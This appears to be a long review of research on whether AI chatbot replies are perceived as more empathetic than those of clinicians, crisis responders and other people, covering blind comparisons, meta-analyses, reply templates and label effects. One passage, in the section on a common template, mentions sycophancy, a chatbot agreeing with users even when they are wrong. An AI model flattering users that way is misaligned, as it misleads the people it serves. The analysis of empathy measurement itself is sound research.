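In a 2019 survey for *Proxy patients' perceptions of genetic counselor empathy responses*, Bouchard, MacFarlane and colleagues (2026) asked 198 women to imagine two patients speaking to a genetic counselor. For each patient, the women chose which of five replies best conveyed the counselor's *understanding*, and about 45% chose the one in which the counselor said sorry for what the patient had been through. They gave sympathy as the reason for only about a fifth of those choices. Many people seem to take an expression of sympathy as a sign of understanding, although the replies also differed in other ways. For example, one of the two "sorry" replies also offered to help find a pain specialist.

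### Feeling empathy and expressing it

People who want to comfort someone may not know how to do it. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, 968 participants each had three four-minute text conversations with an AI playing someone in trouble, such as a person who had just lost their job. Participants said they had shown they understood their partner's pain and emotions "quite a bit" or "very much" 87% of the time. An AI judge gave only 9% an equivalent score. Participants' self-reported general empathy explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their scores. The size of the gap between 87% and 9% depends on how strict the judge was, but strictness alone wouldn't explain why people who thought they had done well scored no better than the rest.

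Some participants got advice between conversations. One group watched two short videos, another received about 120 words of personal feedback from an AI coach after each of the first two conversations, and a third got both.

| Training | Average gain in overall score (standard deviations) | Participants who reliably improved |
|---|---|---|
| None | Comparison group | 2.9% |
| Videos | 0.55 | 9.0% |
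| AI coach | 0.98 | 21.6% |
| Both | 1.26 | 26.3% |

Coached participants acknowledged feelings more, asked more questions and gave less unsolicited advice. Human judgments supported the improvement measured by the AI judge. When 150 people compared pairs of conversations, they chose the one with the higher AI score 73% of the time if the scores were 5 points apart and 93% if they were 10 points apart.

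This experiment shows a gap between feeling empathy and expressing it. It can't show a gap between expressing empathy and understanding someone accurately, because the AI partners followed a background story and gave no report of their own feelings to compare with participants' judgments. Participants scored higher on "demonstrating understanding" when they paraphrased what the partner had written, so they could earn a high score without inferring anything the partner hadn't already said. Coaching might still make people more accurate with a real person, since it taught them to ask questions, which helped the couples in Eyal and colleagues' experiment, but the coaching experiment didn't test this.

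### Is feeling understood enough?

These findings could support the use of ordinary empathy ratings. If clients' ratings predict recovery better than accuracy tests do, and newlyweds are happier when they feel understood whether or not they are, then perceived empathy may be what helps people and the right thing to measure. The newlywed finding is the best evidence for this view, because feeling understood predicted changes over the next nine months.

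However, people who are doing well may also remember a helper more kindly. Vitinius, Tieden and colleagues (2018), in *Perceived Psychotherapist's Empathy and Therapy Motivation as Determinants of Long-Term Therapy Success*, found that former inpatients whose depression had improved more rated their therapists as more empathic, with a correlation of about 0.24. The patients gave these ratings 10 to 38 months after leaving the hospital, when they also reported how depressed they were, so their recovery may have improved their opinion of the therapist, rather than the therapist's empathy helping them recover.

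The argument for measuring perceived empathy also mainly supports asking the person who needs help. Outside observers' ratings predicted therapy outcomes to some extent, but those observers usually listened to parts of real sessions, so their results are weak support for relying on a stranger who has read one reply to somebody else.

Another possibility is that accuracy matters for outcomes that most of these researchers didn't record, since they mostly asked about satisfaction, trust, anxiety and other feelings. A patient can feel calm and cared for after agreeing to a treatment she wouldn't have chosen if the doctor had understood what she wanted. Pollmann and Finkenauer suggest that knowing a partner well might make it easier to organize daily life together, though they didn't measure this. *Couple Similarity in Empathic Accuracy and Relationship Well-being* cites research linking accuracy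 to more effective support and more accommodating behavior during conflict. The finding about therapists who misjudged clients' positive emotions also fits, since those clients had more symptoms by the next session. This evidence is promising but thin, and it doesn't show that accuracy caused the better results.

Both views could be right, depending on the kind of help. Someone evaluating a service that only offers comfort could reasonably rely on recipients' ratings. If the service also gives advice, they need to test the accuracy of its understanding separately, because even spouses can't judge how well their partner knows them by how understood they feel.

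## Blind comparisons of AI and clinicians

Comparisons of AI with clinicians are usually blind, which means that raters score replies for empathy without knowing whether a clinician or a model wrote them. In most of these comparisons, the raters have never met the patient and know about them only from one message.

### The Reddit study

*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) started this line of research. The researchers randomly selected 195 questions posted in October 2022 on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum with about 474,000 members where anyone can ask a medical question and volunteers answer. Each question had an answer from a physician whose credentials the forum's moderators had checked. In December 2022, the researchers gave the same questions to ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5. They removed wording that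 revealed the source, such as "I'm an artificial intelligence", and showed each pair of replies, in random order, to three licensed health professionals.

The raters chose the better reply and then scored both replies on two five-point scales, one for the "quality of information provided" and one for "the empathy or bedside manner provided". The second scale was the study's only measure of empathy.

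Raters preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of the 585 comparisons. Its empathy scores averaged 3.65, while the physicians' averaged 2.15, just above "slightly empathetic". Three raters scored each reply, and 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies had an average empathy score of 4 or more, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'. This roughly tenfold difference in the share of replies depends heavily on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 3, the shares are 85.1% and 19.5%, a ratio of about 4.

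Ayers and colleagues printed some of the replies, which give an idea of what the raters rewarded. One person had splashed bleach in an eye and feared going blind. The physician wrote that it sounded fine, advised flushing the eye, and gave the number for Poison Control. ChatGPT said it was sorry to hear about the accident, then explained in detail how to rinse the eye and when to get help. ChatGPT's reply scored 4.67 for empathy, and the physician's scored 2.33.

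ChatGPT also scored high with a reply that expressed no sympathy and didn't mention how the person might be feeling. This person had run into a metal bar and had a headache and a lump on the head. Both replies listed warning signs, and ChatGPT added an explanation of concussion and some advice about rest. The empathy scores were again 4.67 for ChatGPT and 2.33 for the physician, though the raters thought the physician's information was slightly better. They seem to have treated thoroughness and full, polite sentences as part of a good bedside manner. That is a reasonable way to read the question they had to answer, but it has little to do with whether either writer understood the patient.

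The researchers averaged the three raters' scores because they saw empathy as subjective, with no "ground truth", like the quality of a figure skating routine. That is fair for how kind a reply sounds, but there is a correct answer about what a patient feared most, and the patient could have supplied it.

Ayers and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They note that the raters were coauthors, that nobody had validated the empathy item, that raters may have mistaken length for empathy, and that patients might have judged the replies differently. They also suggest that later researchers separate "communicating the patient is understood" from expressing remorse. A replication by Ruben and colleagues, *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (2025), found the same chatbot advantage in a large online sample, so the result doesn't depend on the original raters.

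### Fifteen studies, very different results

In their meta-analysis, *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025) found 15 similar studies available by November 2024, all of which used questions or complaints from real patients. In 13 of them, at least one AI model scored significantly higher for empathy than the human professionals. The reviewers could pool results for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 from a slightly different set of 13 studies. The standardized difference was 0.87 in favor of AI (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). The reviewers calculate that a ChatGPT reply would seem more empathetic than a human one about 73% of the time.

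That average of 0.87 combines very different results, from −0.99, in favor of dermatologists, to 2.08, in favor of GPT-4 over hospital staff who answered complaints. Howcroft and colleagues estimate that 97% of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance, so someone who runs a particular clinic can't learn much from the average. The nine GPT-4 studies had an average difference of 1.03. Given how much they varied, a new study of the same kind could plausibly find anything from no difference to a difference of about 2.1. The four GPT-3.5 studies averaged 0.51, with a confidence interval that included zero, but there were too few studies to show that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

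The size of a difference also depends on how researchers calculate it. Howcroft and colleagues calculated a standardized difference of 1.91 for the Reddit study, while Lee and colleagues had estimated about 1.6. The higher figure comes from scores averaged over three raters, which vary less than individual ratings, so the same gap gives a larger standardized difference.

Both exceptions involved dermatology. In one study, physician raters found dermatologists' replies more empathetic than GPT-3.5's. Raters who weren't physicians also favored the dermatologists, but the difference could be due to chance. In the other study, coders counted statements of appreciation, acknowledgment and compassion instead of rating empathy. They compared chats with dermatologists to chats with Med-PaLM 2, a medical model from Google. The dermatologists made more of these statements overall, but Med-PaLM 2 made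 more of the compassionate kind, even though it hadn't been prompted to sound empathetic. The two studies used different models and methods, so they are weak evidence that dermatology differs from other specialties.

### What the raters had to judge

Researchers asked about empathy in many ways. The table gives the wording that Howcroft and colleagues report for ten of the studies, along with the standardized difference in each. Positive numbers mean AI scored higher.

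| Human writers and AI model | What raters scored | What this asks about | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians on Reddit, GPT-3.5 | "empathy or bedside manner" | Tone | 1.91 |
| Physicians on a German website, GPT-4 | "How empathetic or friendly is the response?" | Tone | 1.44 |
| Thyroid surgeons, GPT-4 | "compassion of the response" | Care | 1.42 |
| Mental health professionals, GPT-4 | "empathic concern" | Care | 0.97 |
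| Physicians answering autism questions, GPT-4 | "respect, communication, compassion, and emotional connection" | Tone and care | 0.80 |
| Reception nurses, GPT-3.5 with human supervision | "consideration for the patient's perspective" | Understanding, on a scale that starts at "detached tone" | 0.79 |
| Lupus specialists, GPT-4 | How well the answer "conveys understanding and care" | Understanding and care | 0.23 |
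| Neurologists, GPT-3.5 | The ten-item CARE questionnaire | Several things, including understanding | 0.15 |
| Patient relations staff, GPT-4 | "Empathy" | Up to the rater | 2.08 |
| Dermatologists, GPT-3.5 | "level of empathy demonstrated" | Up to the rater | −0.99 |

AI's lead is smallest in the three studies whose measures mention understanding or the patient's perspective. This may be a coincidence, since the studies also differed in their models, raters and patients, and the neurology study used only four patient emails. Still, the pattern is a reason not to assume that AI's lead is as large in the other qualities people call empathy as it is in friendliness.

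Even the questions about understanding measure only whether a reply conveys it, and both of the warm replies to the promoted user would. A study of cancer questions, which isn't in the table, went further than the others by having clinicians score "cognitive" and "emotional" empathy separately. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude all scored higher than the oncologists, but these raters also had only the text to judge.

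Of the 15 studies, 14 used an unvalidated measure, usually a single item the researchers had written themselves. The other, the neurology study, used the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) questionnaire, which is validated but was designed for face-to-face consultations.

### Who rated and who replied

None of the raters in the 15 studies had asked the questions themselves. Some were doctors, nurses or students, and others were patients with the same illness who stood in for the person who had asked. These groups didn't always agree. In the lupus study, specialists who read the Chinese replies gave GPT-4 a lead of 0.48 points out of 10, while lupus patients gave it a lead of only 0.18, which could be chance. With the English replies, patients saw a clear difference (1.32 points) but specialists didn't (0.13).

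Like the AI, the clinicians usually didn't know the patient. *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (2024), the German study in the table, is typical. The researchers collected 100 questions from a public website where specialists answer people they have never met, and they told GPT-4 to reply "as if you were a physician". Using doctors who don't know the patient puts both sides on an equal footing, but it also takes away prior knowledge of the patient, a doctor's main advantage in understanding them.

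Clinicians answered their own patients, with access to their records, in only two of the 15 studies. One was the dermatology study, which favored the humans by 0.99. In the other, a study of messages to an internal medicine practice, GPT-4 led by 0.48, well below the average. Two studies are too few to establish that familiarity with the patient closes the gap, especially since the second measured empathy by whether reviewers gave it as a reason for finding a draft useful.

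A proxy rater may also miss the benefit of a clinician knowing the patient. Suppose a dermatologist knows that a patient is terrified of melanoma because her mother died of it, and writes, "I looked at it again this morning, and it's nothing like your mum's." The patient could find this very comforting, while a stranger comparing it with three paragraphs of general reassurance might find it abrupt.

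### Length and effort

ChatGPT's replies in the Reddit study averaged 211 words, compared with 52 for the physicians' replies. The physicians were unpaid volunteers, and a quarter of their replies had 17 words or fewer. It is hard to sound caring in so few words, so some of ChatGPT's lead in empathy ratings may come from writing more.

Ayers and colleagues found that raters preferred ChatGPT's replies to physicians' 78.6% of the time. This fell to 71.4% among physician replies longer than the median, and to 62.0% among the longest quarter. Longer physician replies also scored higher for empathy, though still well below ChatGPT's.

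A study of questions about breast reconstruction, one of the 15 in the meta-analysis, tested the effect of length more directly by having ChatGPT write both full and brief replies. Medical students rated the full replies as significantly more empathetic than replies from plastic surgeons and their colleagues. The brief replies also scored higher than the clinicians', but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.125). The study was small, so brief replies could still have an advantage.

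Yong (2024) compared GPT-4 with hospital staff who answer patients' complaints. GPT-4's replies averaged 238 words and the staff's averaged 76. The 188 raters, most of them health care workers, gave GPT-4 a median of 8 out of 10 for empathy and the staff a median of 4. Across all replies, scores on the four rating scales rose by 0.015 to 0.019 points per extra word. But that figure doesn't separate the effect of length from that of authorship, because GPT-4's replies were both longer and rated higher. When Yong analyzed the two groups separately, longer replies scored higher only if staff had written them, while GPT-4's scores were high regardless of length.

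This has at least two possible explanations. Length may help only up to a point, which even GPT-4's shorter replies had passed. Or length may matter less in itself than as a sign of effort. Staff who write 150 words about a complaint are probably also trying harder to be kind, whereas GPT-4 uses much the same tone in every reply.

Comparing models with people who write equally long replies helps separate the effect of length from that of authorship. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) hired freelancers with a background in psychology to answer 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. The freelancers' replies averaged 234 words, the same as GPT-4 Turbo's and more than those of Llama 3.1 (147) and Qwen2.5 (166). Raters still found the models more empathetic, giving them average scores of 4.14 to 4.20, compared with 3.71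 for the freelancers, so length can't be the whole explanation. However, the standardized differences were 0.37 to 0.45, much smaller than the 1.91 in the Reddit study.

AI's lead over clinicians can also disappear. For *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, Kokita, Haruna and colleagues (2026) wrote 15 questions that patients or relatives might ask near the end of life in intensive care. Specialists in Japan with over 10 years' experience were told to answer clearly and empathetically, and GPT-5 answered with a prompt that also emphasized empathy. Other specialists revised drafts by GPT-5. Then 45 people rated every reply from 1 to 5 without knowing how it was produced. The table shows the median empathy scores.

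| Raters | Physicians alone | GPT-5 alone | GPT-5 drafts revised by physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 doctors and nurses | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 15 people outside health care | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.1 |

The scores of the physicians and GPT-5 didn't differ significantly in the main analysis. In a second analysis, GPT-5 scored 0.22 points higher than the physicians among the people outside health care. GPT-5's replies were the shortest, with a median of 234 Japanese characters compared with 336 for the physicians, but longer replies didn't get higher scores.

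The revised drafts did much better than either, although this may be because someone had worked on them twice. Kokita and colleagues didn't test what happens when one physician revises another's draft. Agreement between raters was also low, at about 0.28 for individual empathy ratings on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

This was a small study at one hospital, and it didn't involve real families waiting for answers, but it suggests that AI's lead in the earlier studies came partly from comparing it with clinicians who were writing quickly and had no particular reason to sound warm. That may still be the right comparison for a hospital that wants to know how its messages come across now, but it is weaker evidence of what clinicians can do.

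### Against crisis responders

If clinicians score badly because they are busy or focused on the medical problem, people who specialize in emotional support should do better. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, tested this by collecting replies from GPT-4 and from five trained volunteers at a Toronto crisis helpline to ten short first-person descriptions of good and bad experiences, which they had created. In two earlier experiments, they used replies from the five members of the public, out of a group of ten, who wrote the most compassionate replies.

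Raters scored each reply on how much it reflected the emotional state in the description, how compassionate it was, and how impersonal it was, with more impersonal replies scoring lower. In the first experiment, GPT-4 averaged 4.08 out of 5 and the selected members of the public averaged 3.50, a standardized difference of 0.73. Blind raters scored GPT-4 0.83 points higher than the crisis responders and preferred its reply 74% of the time. GPT-4's advantage was larger for bad experiences than for good ones.

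Among raters who knew which replies came from AI, GPT-4's lead over the crisis responders shrank to 0.38 points, but these raters still preferred GPT-4's replies 62% of the time.

In the last experiment, 58 people saw labeled replies and scored them for understanding, validation and caring. GPT-4 scored higher on all three, with standardized differences of 1.02 for caring, 0.59 for validation and 0.51 for understanding. The understanding items covered paraphrasing the experience, asking more about it and expressing understanding. Nobody could have checked whether the replies were accurate, because the people in the descriptions were hypothetical.

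In an extra comparison, the crisis responders also did no better than the selected members of the public. Ovsyannikova and colleagues suggest that time pressure and difficult cases may wear down professionals' empathy. The test may also not measure what the responders are good at. They are trained for telephone calls, in which they can ask a question, hear the answer and change their minds, and those skills don't help with a single written reply.

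Removing the labels doesn't guarantee that raters are blind to the source. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) had three physicians compare answers from GPT-3.5 and human experts to 70 questions about medication. The researchers had removed any statements that revealed the source, but the raters still recognized between 98.6% and 100% of the AI replies. They preferred the human experts' answers, though they weren't rating empathy. If raters in empathy studies can also recognize AI replies, knowing the source would usually lower the AI's scores, so its lead might be even larger with perfect blinding. Raters who are enthusiastic about AI could instead raise its scores.

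### Reviews and newer models

*AI-Generated Empathy*, the 2026 review by Ong and colleagues, extended beyond medicine. It covered 23 studies, according to APS Observer's *Teaching* column. Most often, independent raters scored the replies, but in some studies participants rated their own conversations with AI. The statistics are in a companion paper, *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses*. Gueorguieva and colleagues, who include Ong, report as its main result that all 19 comparisons favored AI, with an average standardized difference (Hedges' g) of 0.54.

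With a difference of that size, an AI reply would seem more empathetic than a human one about 65% of the time, compared with the 73% that Howcroft and colleagues calculated. The figure may be lower because many of the human writers in this wider literature were trying to be supportive, while many of the clinicians were trying to answer a medical question.

The agreement among the 19 comparisons makes it very unlikely that AI's lead in perceived empathy is due to chance, but it doesn't make the ratings a better test of understanding.

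In a newer medical review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026) searched for studies up to March 2025. AI scored significantly higher for empathy in five of six direct comparisons, and the pooled difference across four studies was 1.02 (0.44 to 1.60). Not all of this evidence is new, because it includes the Reddit study and the neurology study, which Howcroft and colleagues had already counted. Richter, Buszello and colleagues found no randomized trials of how AI affects communication between doctors and patients.

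More recent models have the same advantage over physicians on Reddit. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (2026), assessors judged replies from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in ten areas, including empathy. Both models did significantly better on empathy than physicians on the forum, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than GPT-5. GPT-5 had no clear lead over the specialists in the intensive-care study, so which clinicians a model is compared with seems to matter at least as much as the model's age.

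### What a high rating can establish

Blind comparison is a sound way to study perceived empathy because raters see two replies to the same message without knowing who wrote them, so any consistent preference has to come from the text. The results indicate that outside readers usually find a model's single written reply more empathetic than what clinicians write in their ordinary work. The lead is smaller or absent when the people writing have time and are told to be warm.

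Howcroft and colleagues go further, writing that text-based AI is unlikely to "cause harm through deficits in empathy". They also say that empathy in health care generally means the ability to understand a patient's emotions, but none of the ratings they reviewed tested that understanding against the patient's own account. A reply that soothes a patient about the wrong fear could therefore get top ratings despite having a deficit in empathy by their definition.

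High empathy scores are some indirect evidence that a model understands people, because raters do catch the more obvious misreadings. But much of what looks like understanding takes no inference. One patient in the Reddit study had found a lump and wrote that he was worried about cancer. ChatGPT's reply acknowledged the "concern about the possibility of penile cancer" and scored twice as high for empathy as the physician's reply, which didn't mention cancer. Because ChatGPT was repeating a fear the patient had stated, its reply doesn't show whether it could have recognized one he had left out.

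The psychologist Mark Thornton, speaking to the Association for Psychological Science, explained AI's high ratings by comparing them to the wisdom of the crowd, in which the average of many people's guesses is better than most of the individual guesses. A model trained on huge numbers of human messages produces something like a blend of them, without the clumsy parts. If he is right, its replies should suit the typical person who would send a given message. A proxy rater, who also knows nothing about the sender beyond the message, has to imagine a typical person too. The model's reply and the rater's judgment would then tend to match even when both are wrong about the sender, and adding more raters of the same kind would not expose the mistake.

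## What raters respond to

To learn why raters usually find AI replies more empathetic, some researchers have broken replies into parts and counted each kind. Others have kept the words the same and changed who readers think wrote them.

### What ChatGPT's replies contained

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall did both in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (2025), using replies from the Reddit study by Ayers and colleagues. They randomly chose 65 of its 195 patient questions, each with one reply from a physician and one from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). Each of 1,454 American adults read one question and one reply, imagined being the patient, and rated the reply from 1 to 5. ChatGPT's replies averaged 3.25 for empathy and the physicians' averaged 2.60. The formula in the first section gives a standardized difference of about 0.83, but Ruben and colleagues report 0.56 because they divided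 by the spread of the differences between paired replies.

Eleven trained students scored the replies for 13 features on a three-point scale from "not present" to "very present". They didn't know that any of the replies came from AI. Five or six students scored each reply. In the table, a negative difference means the physicians' replies scored higher.

| Feature | ChatGPT | Physicians | Standardized difference |
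|---|---|---|---|
| Seems hurried or rushed | 1.11 | 2.42 | −1.82 |
| Personalized, active listening | 2.41 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| Collaborative language | 2.37 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Encourages follow-up | 2.71 | 1.61 | 1.44 |
| Clear structure | 2.04 | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| Biomedical information | 2.07 | 1.51 | 1.28 |
| Non-judgmental language | 2.15 | 1.58 | 0.84 |
| Validation or concern | 1.81 | 1.19 | 0.79 |
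| Psychosocial or emotional information | 1.65 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| Praise for seeking help | 1.26 | 1.09 | 0.66 |
| Reassurance | 1.75 | 1.46 | 0.44 |
| Directive language | 1.58 | 1.78 | −0.32 |
| Medical jargon | 1.28 | 1.28 | −0.01 |

The features closest to expressed sympathy are validation, reassurance and praise, and ChatGPT used all three more than the physicians did. But the differences were much larger for signs of time and attention, such as not seeming rushed, which fits with how short many of the physicians' replies were. This also helps explain why ChatGPT's reply about concussion scored so high for bedside manner without expressing any sympathy.

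The researchers then grouped the features and tested how well the groups predicted empathy ratings. The groups explained 62% of the variation in ratings of the physicians' replies but only 22% for ChatGPT's. For both, the most relevant group included validation, reassurance and active listening. Most of the variation in ChatGPT's ratings therefore came from something the students hadn't scored, or from chance.

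None of the 13 features measures accuracy, and this matters in one pair of replies that Ruben and colleagues printed. A 28-year-old whose cardiologist was checking for a narrowed aorta had read that people who aren't treated for it as infants live to 35 on average, and was "actually freaking out". ChatGPT wrote that the anxiety was understandable, explained the condition, and suggested seeing a mental health professional, but never mentioned the figure of 35. The physician explained that the statistic describes people who never get treatment, pointed out that the patient had few symptoms, and promised that the patient wouldn't suddenly drop dead. ChatGPT's reply has more of the language the students were looking for, such as naming the emotion and calling it understandable, but the physician's reply does more to address what the patient said was frightening.

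Ruben and colleagues suggest that such phrases may have impressed participants partly because people rarely hear them from doctors. If so, AI's lead could shrink as doctors and software use them more often.

### A general good impression

Participants also rated the quality of the information, how much they trusted the reply, how good it was, and how much they would like a doctor to answer them that way. ChatGPT led by a similar margin on all five ratings, 0.8 to 1.1 points, whether participants thought they were reading a chatbot or a physician.

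Correlated ratings like these suggest a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences judgments of separate qualities. Each participant rated a single reply on five questions in a row, so someone who liked it could easily have given it high marks on all five, as therapy clients may do with a therapist they like.

A less troubling explanation is that ChatGPT's replies may have deserved higher marks on every question because they were longer, clearer and more informative. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need replies that are good in one way and bad in another, such as a gentle reply with a medical error. If the error lowered empathy ratings as well as quality ratings, or the gentle tone raised quality ratings, that would be evidence of a halo. Ruben and colleagues didn't check whether the replies were medically correct and recommend that later researchers do so.

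### A common template

Gueorguieva and colleagues looked at the order of a reply's parts as well as what they were. They defined ten "tactics" that a coder can find in a text:

- emotional expression ("I'm so sorry")
- validation ("That makes sense")
- empowerment ("You've got this")
- paraphrasing ("It sounds like you…")
- reappraisal ("It wasn't your fault")
- information
- advice
- self-disclosure ("That happened to me too")
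- assistance ("I'm here if you want to talk")
- questioning

Coders mark which phrase uses which tactic, and each tactic has a letter. If the same tactic appears several times in a row, it counts once. A reply to the promoted user might look like this:

| Phrase | Tactic | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| I'm sorry this feels so complicated. | Emotional expression | X |
| You got the promotion, and everyone is thrilled. | Paraphrasing | P |
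| Mixed feelings are normal. | Validation | V |
| You earned this. | Empowerment | E |
| Try listing what you want from your career. | Advice | A |
| Many employers offer coaching to new managers. | Information | I |

The whole reply becomes the string XPVEAI, and the researchers searched such strings for common patterns. The most basic one they found was:

`X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`

This is a regular expression, a standard notation for patterns in text. Square brackets mean "any of these letters", a question mark makes the item before it optional, and a plus sign means the item before it appears at least once. In the example, `X?` matches the apology, `[PV]+` matches the paraphrase and the validation, `[XE]?` matches "You earned this", and `[AIP]+` matches the advice and the information. The reply would still fit without the apology or "You earned this". A reply that began with "Do you want the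 new job?" would not fit, because the pattern has to match from the first letter and has no place for questions.

A reply can match the pattern and then continue differently, so the researchers also tested longer versions, which alternate between supportive statements and more advice, information or paraphrasing. The table shows how many replies matched the basic pattern, and how many matched the longest version or ended after completing a shorter one.

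| Writers | Basic pattern | Longest version |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers with a psychology background | 61.0% | 40.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88.1% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.1% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 91.1% | 90.1% |
| Reddit commenters | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| GPT-4o | 71.9% | 68.9% |
| Llama 3.3 | 87.9% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3 | 61.9% | 59.9% |

The first four rows cover 593 replies to 101 posts, with the replies coded by people. The researchers developed the patterns on these replies, so the patterns should fit them well. The other rows are a fairer test because they use 1,000 new posts, with replies from three newer models and the most popular Reddit comment of at least 100 words on each post. Claude Sonnet 4.5 coded these, and it agreed with the human coders fairly well on paraphrasing and less well on validation. In replies that matched the longest version of the pattern, the pattern accounted for 81%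 to 92% of the models' text.

The contrast with people is less clear than it looks in the table. The prompt told the models to write "an appropriate and empathic response", and the freelancers had similar instructions, but nobody had asked the Reddit commenters to be empathetic. 68% of the commenters also shared a personal experience, which the pattern has no letter for. The table also compares single models with groups of people, and one kind person answering 1,000 posts might settle into a formula too. The researchers couldn't rule out that some freelancers had used AI, which would make the human replies look more formulaic than they were.

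Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that the template helps to explain why people like AI's replies. This is plausible, since the three older models' replies were formulaic and raters preferred them to the freelancers'. But raters could have preferred them for other reasons. Researchers could test the explanation directly by giving raters the same content in different orders, or by comparing ratings of replies from the same model that do and don't fit the template.

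The researchers acknowledge that using one template for every kind of problem ignores some of the differences between people. They add that the models keep referring to what the person wrote, so the replies aren't like an automated voicemail message. They also warn that reliable validation looks much like sycophancy, in which a chatbot agrees with its users even when they are wrong. Validation can help or harm someone depending on their situation, which a template barely reflects.

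The template also leaves out questions, though asking is the most reliable way to learn what someone feels. Only 5.9% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies contained a question, along with 10.9% of Llama 3.1's and 0.9% of Qwen2.5's. The way researchers collect replies may partly explain this, since a question serves no purpose when the model can write only one reply. Ruben and colleagues also excluded any reply that asked for more information, because it implied that the conversation had continued. In a real conversation, asking the promoted user what was bothering her would be an excellent reply.

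### When paraphrase shows understanding

Paraphrasing was the models' most consistent tactic, appearing in 95% to 100% of each model's replies. It is also the hardest to interpret, because the coding guide counts both "You said you just left your job" and "You must be terrified" as paraphrasing. The first repeats what the person wrote, while the second infers a feeling the person may not have mentioned.

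Here are three sentences that a coder would mark as paraphrases of the promotion message:

1. You got the promotion, and you feel you ought to be happy.
2. You're sad to be leaving your old work.
3. You doubt that you can do the new job.

Of the 100 people who might send this message, 60 doubt themselves and 40 are sad about leaving their old work. Sentence 1 is true of all 100 because it only repeats what they wrote, so a model could produce it without identifying which group the user belongs to. Sentences 2 and 3 go beyond the message and could be wrong, so checking them with the user would help show whether the model had understood her. All three sentences get the letter P, so a model that paraphrases in every reply might understand all of its users or none of them.

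Restating someone's words takes some understanding. The model has to follow a long and possibly confused post, and what it repeats can show what it understood. Sentence 1 repeats "ought to be happy", which hints that something is wrong. A reply that mentioned only the promotion would miss that hint. Restating is also useful in conversation because the other person can correct a misunderstanding, but nobody can do that when a rater scores a single reply to a stranger.

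Raters may give restatement as much credit as inference. Ruben and colleagues give "You mentioned that this has been going on for several months" as an example of the active listening that medical students could learn from chatbots. Active listening was one of the largest differences between ChatGPT and the physicians, yet a program could produce that sentence by copying a phrase and changing "I" to "you". Researchers who counted therapists' reflections without checking whether they were correct also gave credit without establishing that the therapist had understood the client.

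Coders could at least separate restatements from inferences, because the message and the reply are enough to tell whether a sentence goes beyond what the person wrote. They would need more information to tell whether an inference is right.

### The same words with a different label

Other researchers have looked for a label effect, a change in ratings when the same reply is attributed to a human rather than an AI. The largest set of experiments is in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, by Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), a different team from Ruben's. Across nine studies, 6,282 people received AI-written replies to their own emotional situations, labeled as coming from either a human or an AI. People who thought a human had replied found the reply more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions. The effect held across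 several models, reply lengths and response delays.

Zhao (2025) describes the first of these studies in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*. Participants wrote about a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds while an AI or another participant was supposedly writing, and then saw a reply from GPT-4. They rated replies labeled as human 0.34 standard deviations higher in empathy, so the average one scored higher than about 63% of those labeled as AI. Zhao repeated the study with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 272 people and found a difference of 0.47.

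Each participant received a reply to their own story, so the two groups didn't read identical replies. But participants were assigned their labels at random and the model wrote every reply in the same way, so the replies should have been equally good on average. Because participants rated replies about their own feelings, the label effect is a problem for recipients' ratings as well as those of proxy raters.

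Participants who were told that a human had replied gave lower ratings when they thought AI had helped, an effect similar to that of an AI label. Zhao didn't find a clear effect of this kind, possibly because the replication was much smaller.

In one set of studies, Rubin and colleagues prompted the model to emphasize understanding, shared feeling or care. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, people rated the replies that emphasized understanding almost the same whether they were labeled as human or AI. The human label raised ratings mainly for replies that emphasized shared feeling or care, perhaps because people are willing to believe that a machine understands them but not that it cares.

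Labels can also affect ratings other than empathy. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), participants found medical advice less empathic (d = 0.27) and less reliable (d = 0.28) when it was labeled as written by an AI instead of a human. Labeling it as written by a human and an AI together lowered both ratings by about as much. The labels did not affect how easy participants found the advice to understand, so they weren't marking AI down on every question.

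Ruben and colleagues varied both the text of a reply and its stated author, so their results show how much each one affects ratings. They told some participants that a physician had written ChatGPT's reply, and others that a chatbot had written the physician's.

| Average rating (1–5) | ChatGPT's reply, chatbot label | ChatGPT's reply, physician label | Physician's reply, chatbot label | Physician's reply, physician label |
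|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 3.30 | 3.65 | 2.33 | 2.58 |
| Information quality | 3.94 | 4.19 | 3.10 | 3.22 |
| Trust | 3.58 | 3.94 | 2.76 | 3.12 |
| Would like a doctor to reply this way | 3.45 | 3.86 | 2.60 | 2.79 |
| How good the reply was | 3.66 | 4.05 | 2.78 | 2.95 |

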